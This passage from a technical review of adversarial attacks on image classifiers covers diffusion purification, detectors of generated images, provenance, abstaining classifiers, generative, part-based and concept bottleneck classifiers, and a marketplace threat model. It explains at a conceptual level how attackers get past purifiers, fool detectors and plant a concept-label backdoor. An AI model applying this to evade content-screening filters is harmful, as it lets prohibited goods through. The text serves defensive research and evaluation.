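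In the original experiments, Nie and colleagues switched to a denoising procedure with much less randomness. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They concluded that randomness protects the classifier. But randomness also makes the gradient noisy, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this can produce a false sense of robustness. The same drop would appear if the attack averaged over too few random samples.

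*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purified images respond to small changes and finds that purification rarely restores the original response. It mostly smooths or redirects the attacker's changes, and an attacker who can predict the redirection can plan for it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists computing gradients through a purifier among the established methods of image attack.

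### Why a generated image survives cleaning

A diffusion purifier removes what its model considers unlikely. A simplified calculation shows what follows from this. Suppose natural images vary along some direction with standard deviation s, the purifier adds noise with standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero. The best estimate of the original value then keeps this share of the noisy one:

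s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.3, the purifier keeps about 0.1% of any deviation along a direction in which natural images hardly vary (s = 0.01), so it erases pixel patterns that almost never occur in photographs. It keeps 99% of a deviation along a direction in which natural images vary a great deal (s = 3). Changes in pose, viewpoint and background are of this second kind, because photographs show dogs in many places and positions.

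The purifier should keep such variation, because turning every unusual corgi into a corgi on a lawn facing the camera would destroy benign pictures as well. But a concept-based attack searches the same variations for an image that the classifier gets wrong, using the same type of model as the purifier. The resulting image already fits the purifier's model of a picture that needs no cleaning.

Some attacks on existing photographs exploit the same weakness. DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues (2025), makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them with perceptual measures such as LPIPS, so the altered picture stays closer to the statistics of natural images. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced a variant of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO*'s own purifier kept substantially more accuracy, including on images made to attack the DiffPure variant. However, the purifier's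 designers ran the comparison, and the test images were still alterations of existing pictures.

### AdvDiff after DiffPure

Hu, Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure directly on generated images in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (October 2025). Their attack starts from a written instruction, such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", and uses no original photograph. They compared it with other generative attacks and with an ordinary pixel attack, a momentum version of the fast gradient sign method. They made the images using undefended classifiers, then measured how often the images still fooled a classifier after DiffPure had purified them.

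The pixel attack became much less successful after purification, as DiffPure's designers would expect. AdvDiff, which adds the classifier's gradient to the denoising steps, succeeded more often after purification than before. SD-NAE, which adjusts the numerical form of the text prompt, was also resistant. Hu and colleagues' own attack became less successful in most cases, but only to a limited extent. They say AdvDiff and SD-NAE are resistant because both build their images with a diffusion model.

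The striking increase for AdvDiff started from a low level. In the harder of the two tasks, the classifier had to miss the whole broad category, so mistaking one breed of dog for another did not count. Without a defence, AdvDiff's average success there was at most 3.2%, compared with 48% to 57% for Hu and colleagues' attack. Purification also causes errors, because redrawing a picture's fine detail can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A few such errors would be enough to raise a rate of 3%. Hu and colleagues plotted the purification results without giving the rates in their text, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

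The better-supported result is that Hu and colleagues' own attack, SD-NAE, survived cleaning with DiffPure. Its success rate started high, so there was room for a large drop, but cleaning removed only part of the effect even though the images were not designed to get past DiffPure. An adaptive attacker who included the purifier in the search should do at least as well. However, Hu and colleagues did not have people label the images. They checked meaning by generating a non-adversarial picture alongside each attack and measuring how similar the two were. They warn that SD-NAE's success may come partly from pictures whose meaning has changed.

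The same experiment could help show whether the concept-based attack of Zhang and colleagues works through pose and background or through a hidden pixel pattern. DiffPure should remove most of a pixel pattern but leave pose and background intact. A sharp fall in the attack's success rate after purification would suggest that it relies on a pixel pattern, provided that unsteered pictures of the same objects were still classified correctly.

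### Detecting generated images

Zhang and colleagues suggest another countermeasure, which is to detect their images with existing tools for recognising AI-generated content, since a generative model produces them. They mention heatmaps, anomaly detection and frequency analysis, which looks for the regular traces that a generator's processing can leave in an image. They call these tools potentially effective but report no test of them on their own images.

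A detector like this only has to determine whether a camera or a generator produced the picture. Because that doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a corgi, the detector can flag an image that the classifier gets completely wrong.

Detectors that do well on older benchmarks often do worse on pictures in circulation. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected manipulated and generated media that people had encountered online in 2024. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real picture, so guessing gives 0.5. For open-source image detectors, AUC was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52. Fine-tuning on the new material helped, which suggests that detectors need retraining as generators change.

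Compression makes detection harder because it discards fine detail, where many of the traces lie. Partly for this reason, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) built *TrueFake*, a collection of 600,000 images that includes pictures that had passed through three social networks, whose processing can weaken the traces. A platform can avoid some of this damage by checking each file as uploaded, before processing it, but an attacker can compress the picture first.

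Detectors are neural networks too, and small perturbations can fool them. For *RAID*, Eddoubi and colleagues (2025) attacked a group of seven detectors together and produced 72,000 adversarial images. These images also fooled detectors outside the group at a high rate, so an attacker may not need access to the detector a platform uses. An attacker could also adapt Zhang and colleagues' method to fool a detector, by multiplying their product of distributions by another term that favours images the detector classifies as real.

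### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are generated attacks, and assume for now that the rest are real photographs. Its detector catches 95% of generated images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones.

The detector catches 95 attacks, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary images, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,100 flagged images is an attack. For attacks to make up half of the flagged images, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary image in 10,500.

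Many honest users also upload generated pictures. If a fifth of the honest uploads are generated, the counts change as follows.

| Upload | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Honest, generated | 199,980 | 189,981 |
| Honest, real | 799,920 | 7,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 198,075 |

Only about one in 2,085 flagged pictures is now an attack. A better detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would flag all 200,080 generated pictures, and only one in 2,001 of those would be an attack. The remaining error comes from treating every generated picture as adversarial, including harmless ones such as a birthday card made with an image generator.

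These figures are also favourable to the detector, because they assume that attackers do not try to evade it. If attackers cut its detection rate from 95% to 20%, the platform would catch 20 attacks and still flag almost 198,000 legitimate pictures.

Detection makes more sense where a service has reason to refuse all generated images. A bank that asks for a photograph of a customer's face does not want a synthetic one, whether or not it fools the face-matching system. A marketplace could require real photographs of animals for sale. Any generated image would break these rules, and the platform can run the detector on only the small share of uploads they cover. The platform still has to deal with false alarms and with attackers who try to evade detection.

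### What provenance adds

A provenance record is meant to show where a picture came from without anyone having to look for traces in the pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a signed record, called a manifest, which can list the device or program that made the picture and later edits. The manifest also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, which no longer matches if someone changes the picture without updating the record. Forging a new signature requires the signer's private key.

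A valid record from a trusted signer is good evidence about the picture that carries it. But anyone can delete the record, and many programs and websites remove it unintentionally. An attacker who runs an open image generator at home doesn't have to attach one. As long as most legitimate pictures also lack a record, its absence is weak evidence of anything.

A platform could accept only photographs signed by the camera for some purposes. An attacker would then have to steal a signing key or photograph a generated picture on a screen or in print, and in the second case the adversarial effect would have to survive being photographed. The rule would also exclude pictures from honest users whose cameras do not sign them.

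A genuine photograph of a shark on sand could carry a valid provenance signature and still be misclassified. Checking provenance can exclude many generated attacks, but it doesn't correct the classifier errors that those attacks exploit.

### A contest for classifiers that may decline

A classifier with an abstention option can return "don't know" instead of a label. The simplest version abstains when its highest probability falls below a threshold, but an attacker can search for confident errors, much as Zhang and colleagues' aggressive selection rule does.

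In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest to find out whether abstention could make even a very simple task secure. The classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, which the organisers chose because people hardly ever confuse them, so there would be little argument about the right answer.

Defenders were to submit a classifier, and attackers could submit any image, provided human judges agreed it unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake on such an image would break the defence. Abstaining on an attack counted as a success for the defender. To stop a classifier from winning by refusing everything, the rules required it to label at least 80% of ordinary test images.

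This scoring treats a wrong answer and a refusal very differently, which suits a system that can pass difficult cases to someone else. It also avoids the problem with Song and colleagues' success rates, since a defence either survives every valid image or fails. But the coverage rule is generous, because a classifier that abstained on 20% of a million honest uploads would leave 200,000 without an answer.

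The organisers planned a warm-up phase with fixed attacks, including small perturbations and rotations, and meant to open the prize contest to human attackers once defenders had solved it. They published results for the warm-up but never announced a winner of the main prize. The contest was a good test, but nobody has used it to demonstrate a robust bird-or-bicycle classifier, and it did not show that one is impossible.

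### A guarantee for arbitrary test images

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that holds against an attacker who has unlimited computing power, knows the learning algorithm, and can replace test images with any others. No norm limits the changes, and the new images need not resemble the training data.

The guarantee is possible because the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images before answering and may abstain on some of them. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works roughly as follows:

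1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training images.
2. Look for another classifier c from the same family that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees with it on many of the test images.
3. Abstain on every image where c and h disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with h on many of the remaining test images.

Suppose every corgi in the training images stands on grass. One classifier may have learned to recognise the dog and another the grass, and both fit the training data perfectly. They disagree about a corgi on snow, and nothing in the training data shows which is right, so Rejectron refuses to label it. If the two agree on an image, Rejectron keeps the label.

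Let n be the number of training images and also the number of test images, and let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. The VC dimension measures flexibility: it is the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability, two rates are both at most about

√(d/n)

if constants and logarithmic factors are left out. The first is the share of the test batch that the system both labels and gets wrong. The second is the share of ordinary images, drawn from the same source as the training data, on which it abstains. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, each would be about 1%.

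The main theorem assumes that some classifier in the family labels every image correctly, including the attacker's. It also assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting classifier, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues give weaker results for when no classifier in the family is perfect.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for a modern photograph classifier. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and the VC dimension of a deep network is usually at least comparable to its number of parameters. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, d/n is then greater than 1, so the upper limit on the error rate exceeds 100%.

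The guarantee is also weak when attacks are rare, even for very simple classifiers, because the theorem limits errors as a share of the whole batch. For the platform with 1,000,000 uploads and 100 attacks, if d = 1, the smallest useful value, the limit is about √(1/1,000,000) = 0.1%. That allows 1,000 errors, so all 100 attacks could succeed without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is most informative when attackers supply a large part of the batch, because then they cannot make most of their images succeed.

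Rejectron's guarantee of few refusals covers only images from the same source as the training data. If honest users start uploading photos of corgis in unfamiliar places, Rejectron may abstain on many of them, because it cannot distinguish a new background in an honest user's photo from one that an attacker chose.

### Is detection easier than classification?

For small changes, noticing that something is wrong with a picture is nearly as hard as saying what the picture shows. Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can, at least in principle, build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

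For the proof, suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly, and for every image within ε of x it either gives the same label or raises an alarm. An attacker submits an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x. The new classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the system labels without raising an alarm, and returns that label.

The search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. The system accepted that image, so its label must be correct. A detector that works at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that works at 4/255.

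Nobody could run this classifier, because its search may have to go through every combination of allowed pixel values. Even on a small CIFAR-10 picture, a limit of 4/255 allows up to nine values for each of 3,072 numbers. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that detection is easier than robust classification for a computer with limited time. Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 13 published detectors, and found that the claims for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. Such a claim could be true, but weak testing is a more likely explanation.

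The theorem is much less informative about newly generated images. It requires a measure of distance, and every attack must lie close to a clean image that the system accepts. A new picture of a corgi may lie far from every photograph the system has processed. One could define two pictures as close whenever people give them the same label, but the new classifier would then have to search through all pictures with the same human label as the input, which would require already having the label it is meant to predict.

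A detector of generated images could work well even if robust classification remained unsolved, because it might recognise traces left by the generator without identifying what the image shows. But it would depend on those traces surviving an attacker's attempts to remove them, including by small changes to the pixels. Telling real pictures from generated ones under such changes is itself a classification problem with a norm-bounded attacker, and it has all the difficulties of that problem.

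## Do classifiers built on object parts, concepts or generative models resist better?

Purifiers and detectors leave the classifier unchanged, but some researchers have changed what the classifier bases its answer on. An ordinary network can use any pattern that helps predict the label, including fine textures and backgrounds that people ignore. People recognise a corgi by features such as its short legs and pointed ears. If a classifier relied on the same features, an attacker would have to change them to change its answer, and people would then probably see a different animal too.

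Researchers have built this idea into classifiers in several ways. Generative classifiers compare how well each class accounts for the whole image, part-based models first find the parts of an object, and concept bottleneck models first predict a list of attributes that people can read. Almost all tests of these designs used norm-bounded attacks.

### Analysis by synthesis

An ordinary classifier directly learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which measures how likely the image x is among images of class y, and applies Bayes' rule:

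p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and p(x) is the same for every class. Suppose 4s and 9s are equally common, an image is three times as likely under "4" as under "9", and the other digits have negligible probability. The classifier then gives "4" a probability of 75%.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used this rule in a method they call analysis by synthesis, or ABS. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. To classify an image x, ABS works as follows:

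1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and keep the one with the best score. The score is higher when the decoded image is closer to x, and lower when the code is unusual.
2. Improve that code with 50 gradient steps.
3. Convert the ten final scores into probabilities.

An autoencoder's encoder could compute a code in one pass, but the encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool. Schott and colleagues therefore use the encoder only in training.

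Small changes to x can change the scores only slightly. Suppose the image is at an L2 distance of 3 from its best reconstruction as a 4 and 5 from its best reconstruction as a 9. If an attacker moves the image by 0.5, the first distance can rise to at most 3.5 and the second can fall no lower than 4.5. Ignoring the penalty for unusual codes, the attacker must move the image by at least 1.0 to make the classifier choose 9. Schott and colleagues calculated such a bound for the MNIST test images, and it averaged 0.690. The bound assumes that the search finds the best code for each class, so it is a close estimate and not a strict certificate.

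ABS also handles images that show no digit. Bayes' rule alone can give a confident answer when every class fits badly, because only the ratios between the classes' likelihoods matter. If two classes have likelihoods of 0.000001 and 0.00000001, the first gets a probability of 99%. Adding 0.01 to both likelihoods brings the probabilities to almost exactly 50% each. With a constant like this added, ABS gave no confident answers to images made from random noise, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues confidently labelled unrecognisable images as digits.

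### What ABS resisted

The attacks on ABS were all norm-bounded. The table gives the accuracy after Schott and colleagues applied all their attacks for each norm. In the last column, attacks could alter at most 12 pixels, but could change each by any amount. The "rounded" versions turn every pixel fully black or white before classification.

| MNIST classifier | Unaltered | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | 12 pixels |
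|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

ABS resisted L2 changes and changes to a few pixels far better than adversarial training did, but plain ABS failed almost completely at the L-infinity limit. Rounding each pixel to black or white restored much of its accuracy there, but helped the ordinary network nearly as much. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the midpoint. The strong L-infinity result therefore comes largely from a property of MNIST and is weak evidence about whether the classifier uses human features.

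The adversarial images provide better support for the hypothesis. The smallest L2 changes that fooled ABS often turned the digit into something between the original and the wrong class. An attacker who had to do this would be changing what people see. However, Schott and colleagues only show examples and do not measure how often people would change their label.

The evaluation was broad for its time. The search inside ABS prevents attackers from calculating gradients in the usual way, which Schott and colleagues concede might give it an unfair advantage. So they also estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that need only the classifier's answers, and designed an attack that moves the image towards its best reconstruction as another digit. Their tests also showed that Mądry and colleagues' network was easier to fool than it had seemed. An attack that uses only the network's answers reduced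 the median L2 change needed from above 5 to 1.4.

ABS requires too much computation for larger tasks. With ten classes, it decodes 80,000 images per input, and the same procedure on ImageNet would require eight million. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### One diffusion model for all classes

Diffusion models made generative classification practical for small photographs. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed that after the purifier DiffPure had cleaned an attacked picture, the picture still showed its original class, but the ordinary classifier behind the purifier got it wrong. They therefore removed that classifier and used the diffusion model to choose the label.

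The classifier adds noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise on the assumption that the picture shows a cat, then a dog, and so on. It averages the squared prediction error over many noise levels and prefers the class with the smallest error. If e_y is this average for class y, the probability is

p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_c exp(−e_c)

If the error is 10 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and much larger for every other class, "cat" gets a probability of about 88%. The formula assumes that all classes are equally common and that the error closely tracks the likelihood of the image. A follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), compares the denoised image with the original instead of comparing the noise, and divides the error by the number of pixel values. This division keeps the ranking of the classes and makes the probabilities less extreme.

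Clark and Jaini, and separately Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, built similar classifiers at about the same time. Chen and colleagues note that both groups focused on recognising classes without task-specific training and did not consider adversarial robustness.

Chen and colleagues calculated that a classifier built on a perfect diffusion model would achieve 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because their perfect model fits both the training and the test images. The classifier favours the class whose stored examples are closest to the input, and an attacked test image stays within 8/255 of its stored original. A new picture has no stored original, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what it shows.

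### How robust are diffusion classifiers?

The trained model fell well short of the ideal, with 35.94% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore added a purification step called likelihood maximisation. Before classification, it changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the image more typical under the diffusion model, without assuming which class the image belongs to.

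The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and the last column shows results for an attack that slightly warps the image.

| Defence | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity adversarial training, synthetic images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
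| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Both together | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Most of the L-infinity robustness comes from the preparatory step, which reaches 71.68% with an ordinary classifier. Replacing that classifier with the diffusion classifier adds four points. Comparing p(x | y) across classes does not guarantee any robustness. SBGC, an earlier classifier that makes this comparison using a model closely related to diffusion models, scored 95.04% on unaltered images and 0% under each of the three attacks.

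Against warping, by contrast, the diffusion classifier's score did not change at all, while the adversarially trained network lost more than 90 points. The diffusion model may have learned to recognise objects despite slight warping. Or the attack's gradient search may have failed, as Engstrom and colleagues' search did for rotation. A search without gradients would help decide between these explanations.

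Chen and colleagues tested their combined defence with adaptive attacks. Their main attack leaves likelihood maximisation out of the gradient, an approximation that had made other purifiers seem far more robust than they were. Memory limits meant they could calculate the exact gradient only for a version with one maximisation step. That version kept 69.53% accuracy under the exact gradient and 69.92% under the approximation, which suggests the approximation works here. A third attack, which searched for images that the diffusion model already considers typical, was no stronger. The defence's gradients also varied much less from run to run than DiffPure's.

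The headline figure of 75.67% comes from the five-step version, which has no exact-gradient result. The one-step version, whose robustness is better established, does slightly worse than adversarial training. Even if the 75.67% is accurate, the five-step version's advantage over adversarial training is only about 24 of the 512 images.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A standard diffusion model must run once for every combination of class and noise level, so 1,000 classes and 100 noise levels require 100,000 runs per image. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that one run covers all classes, which would reduce this to 100. Using fewer noise levels hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images but substantially reduced accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues report that the computation required still limits full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet.

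They also cite work in which generative classifiers made errors similar to people's and relied less on spurious correlations, such as the one between an object and its usual background. These findings are more relevant to concept-based attacks than resistance to pixel noise is. But a classifier that avoids common shortcuts on ordinary pictures can still make errors that an attacker can find by searching.

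### Small classifiers on frozen diffusion features

Another approach, which needs less computation, uses the diffusion model only to extract features from the image. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, added noise to an image, passed it through a diffusion model trained without labels, and took the activations from one of its inner layers. They kept the diffusion model frozen and trained a small classifier, called a head, on these activations. The head learns labels in the ordinary way, so the system is not a generative classifier. The experiment tests whether learning to generate images also produces features that are hard to attack.

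The heads appeared robust in norm-bounded tests on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. An attention head, which can weigh the features against one another, scored 73% on unaltered images and 56% under AutoAttack. Another, which used less noise, scored 81% and 46%. Linear heads scored 4% or 5% under AutoAttack.

The first attention head kept 56% under AutoAttack but only 44.38% under APGD, an automatic version of projected gradient descent that is one of AutoAttack's components. This is a warning sign, because a collection of attacks should do at least as much damage as any attack within it. The fresh noise added to each image is a likely cause, since AutoAttack's standard version is designed for classifiers that give the same answer each time they see the same image.

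Huang and colleagues tested this by averaging the attack's gradient over the random noise, which cut the second attention head's accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%. In a separate test, they fixed the noise and trained a linear head on another diffusion model's features. This classifier resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network did, but was not competitive with adversarially trained classifiers. The features therefore have some robustness, but the random noise had made it look much greater than it was.

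Huang and colleagues adversarially trained the diffusion model's encoder itself, which reached 55.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. That was about two percentage points lower than their separate classifier, which used the features only as an additional training signal.

### Finding the parts first

A part-based model explicitly uses an object's visible parts to classify it. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) combines two networks. The first segments the image, giving every pixel a label such as "head", "leg" or "background". The second is a very small classifier that names the object from the resulting map. The two networks are trained together on images labelled with the object's parts as well as its name.

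On three datasets, classifiers trained with part labels were more accurate and more robust than a ResNet-50 given ordinary adversarial training. At the same level of robustness, their accuracy on unaltered images was up to 15 percentage points higher. They also relied less on texture and were less affected by spurious correlations. This is good evidence that part labels help a classifier learn better features.

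However, the robustness tests used only norm-bounded attacks. The part-based models also used adversarial training, so part labels improved that training in these experiments but did not replace it. The first network still takes raw pixels as input, so an attacker can try to make it label a leg as a wheel.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, "concept" means an attribute that people can name, such as black wings. It does not mean a distribution over pictures of one object, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' attack. The model has two stages:

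- g turns the image into a list of concept scores;
- f predicts the class from those scores alone.

On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the usual list has 112 concepts. An expert can inspect the predicted concepts and correct a wrong one before f chooses the species. The design is meant to make decisions easier to understand. It may also seem more secure, since an attacker has to change the predicted concepts to change the label.

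In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) used norm-bounded attacks to remove correct concepts from a model's list, add false ones, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In a medical example, the model gives a knee X-ray the same overall severity grade but falsely reports large bone spurs, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

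How the two stages are trained affects how easy the model is to attack. In sequential training, g learns to predict the concepts first, and f then learns to use them. In joint training, both learn together, so g can adjust its concept scores to help predict the class. Sinha and colleagues found jointly trained models easier to attack, and suggest that their concepts pick up spurious links with the class. As a defence, they perturb images within an L-infinity limit to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible, and train g to predict the original concepts from the perturbed images. In their hybrid version, only g is trained for the first half of training, and both stages are trained for the second.

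The table shows how often the attack removed or substantially changed a targeted concept. ConceptMNIST is MNIST with added concept labels.

| Training | ConceptMNIST | CUB | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The defence helped considerably, but nearly a quarter of the attacks on bird concepts still worked. When the attack tried to disrupt the whole list of X-ray concepts, the average change in a concept score was 0.57 for the jointly trained model and 0.0058 with the defence. The X-ray result needs a further check, because such a small change could mean either that the concepts are very stable or that the attack's gradient had become useless. The experiments also do not measure whether the defence makes the predicted class harder to change.

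### The same concepts, a different class

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, designed an attack that changes the predicted class while keeping every predicted concept the same. It follows projected gradient descent within an L-infinity limit and checks the concept scores at each step. If a predicted concept is about to change, the attack cancels or partly reverses the changes to the pixels responsible.

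This can work because f may receive detailed scores where a person reads only "yes" or "no". Suppose a score above 0.5 means "yes", and f chooses species A when the score for black wings exceeds the score for a long beak by at least 0.5. If an image scores 0.95 for black wings and 0.05 for a long beak, f chooses species A. If an attacker changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, a person still reads "black wings" and "no long beak", but f no longer chooses species A.

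| Dataset | Opsahl and Antun's attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

These are the shares of test images for which the class changed and the concepts did not. The CUB model is a weak example because it had not learned the concepts well. It got at least 15 of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the images, which Opsahl and Antun describe as about as good as guessing, given how few concepts apply to each bird. ConceptShapes, their generated set of simple drawings, is a fairer test because the models did learn its concepts. On it, their special attack succeeded only about four percentage points more often than ordinary PGD, so even PGD, which ignores the concepts, often changed the class without changing them.

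An interpretable layer is therefore not necessarily secure. Sinha and colleagues produced false explanations while leaving the class unchanged, which would mislead an expert who checked the list. Opsahl and Antun changed the class without changing the explanation, so an expert checking the list would have no warning.

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model return a chosen class. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* by changing the concept labels of some training examples so that an unusual combination of concepts became linked to the chosen class. Small changes to an image could later activate this combination, and the complete attack succeeded 53.29% of the time. This threat model differs from attacking a finished classifier, and robustness to altered test images would not rule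 out a backdoor.

### Images generated from a concept

None of these experiments used images generated from a concept. Zhang and colleagues attacked only networks that map pixels directly to labels, while the tests of ABS, diffusion classifiers, frozen features, part-based models and concept bottlenecks made small changes to existing images. The hypothesis has some support for small changes, mainly from ABS and the part-based models, but it hasn't been tested on new pictures of a familiar object.

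The product account of Zhang and colleagues' attack gives a reason to expect generative classifiers to do well, provided they assign "ambulance" a high probability only for pictures that look like ambulances.

But a diffusion classifier only compares classes and does not require any of them to fit well. Its formula also has no added constant like the one in ABS. Every pixel counts towards the error, including the background. Suppose a corgi covers 10% of a picture of a busy road. Assuming "ambulance" instead of "corgi" might raise the average error by 0.10 on the dog's pixels and lower it by 0.02 on the rest. The average error over the whole picture then changes by 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.9 × 0.02 = −0.008, so the classifier chooses "ambulance" even though people can clearly see a corgi. The evidence that generative classifiers avoid background shortcuts suggests this may be uncommon, but an attacker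 only needs to find cases where it happens.

Part-based models can in principle ignore the road. An unusual pose may be harder for them, since a corgi seen from behind shows neither its face nor its chest. Concept bottleneck models have a related weakness in their training data. In the processed CUB dataset, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even if its belly or tail is out of view. A model trained on these labels has to infer hidden features from something else in the picture, possibly the background.

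A first test could use digits to keep the work manageable. An attacker could use Song and colleagues' generator to search for new digits that fool ABS, and people could label the results. ABS does not provide ordinary gradients, but the attacker could estimate them numerically by varying the short latent code. If the search mostly produced digits that people also found ambiguous, that would be the first direct support for the hypothesis on generated images.

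## How should a classifier be tested, and what protection belongs around it?

Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, three ways to reduce the risk from their concept-based attack: train classifiers on concept-based images, detect AI-generated content, and combine methods to suit the application. Training may lower accuracy on ordinary images, and detectors flag harmless generated images as well as attacks, so protection depends largely on how well the methods work together.

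Combining safeguards helps most if they fail on different pictures. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 20% of attacks. Only 0.8% of attacks get past all three if their misses are unrelated, but 20% do if they all miss the same pictures. If each safeguard also wrongly stops 1% of honest uploads, the three together may stop up to 3%.

### Choosing measures for a marketplace

The measures worth using depend on the system and its attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a social or second-hand platform uses a basic classifier to screen uploaded pictures for prohibited goods, such as firearms, knives and protected animals. The seller wants buyers to recognise the exact item and the classifier to give it any harmless label.

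For Gilmer and colleagues, a threat model should also state who moves first. They distinguish five sets of permitted inputs:

| Permitted input | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given example with a change nobody can detect |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given example with any change that keeps its content |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that people would take for a real input |
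| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all |

The marketplace seller faces a content constraint. The picture must show the item, but the seller may photograph or generate any picture that does. Testing the filter only on small changes to existing photographs would miss most of what the seller can do.

Who sees the picture also affects whether it gets reported. Gilmer and colleagues point out that viewers of an illegal boxing stream are on the attacker's side. Buyers looking for a banned item would likewise have no reason to report it, though other users might.

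The order of moves matters because a defender who sees the attacks first can train on them. A marketplace has to deploy its filter first, and sellers can then respond to it. The marketplace can update the filter whenever it finds banned listings, but it may still lag behind a seller who keeps adapting. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, a retuned generator kept fooling a classifier that had been trained on the generator's earlier images.

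Training on concept-based images is more practical for this filter than for a general photograph classifier, because the list of banned items is limited. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues report, one graphics processor would need about 69 days to prepare models of 200 items and another 174 days to generate 1,000 pictures of each. Thirty processors would need just over a week in total. Nobody knows whether the filter would resist newly generated pictures after this training. The platform would also need pictures of permitted lookalikes, such as toy guns, to limit false alarms.

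The platform can add a detector of generated images for listings that require a real photograph. It can also check a listing's text, price and seller history, any of which may reveal a banned item even if the classifier misjudges the picture.

### A test protocol

A platform should test the complete system before relying on it. A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Write down the threat model before running any attack, including how many attempts the attacker gets.
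2. Design an attack for the whole system, with its purifier, detectors and thresholds in place. Search both with and without gradients, because a gradient search can fail where a plain grid search succeeds.
3. Include kinds of attack, objects and generators that played no part in training.
4. Have people label the images that fool the system, mixed with ordinary pictures to check the labellers.
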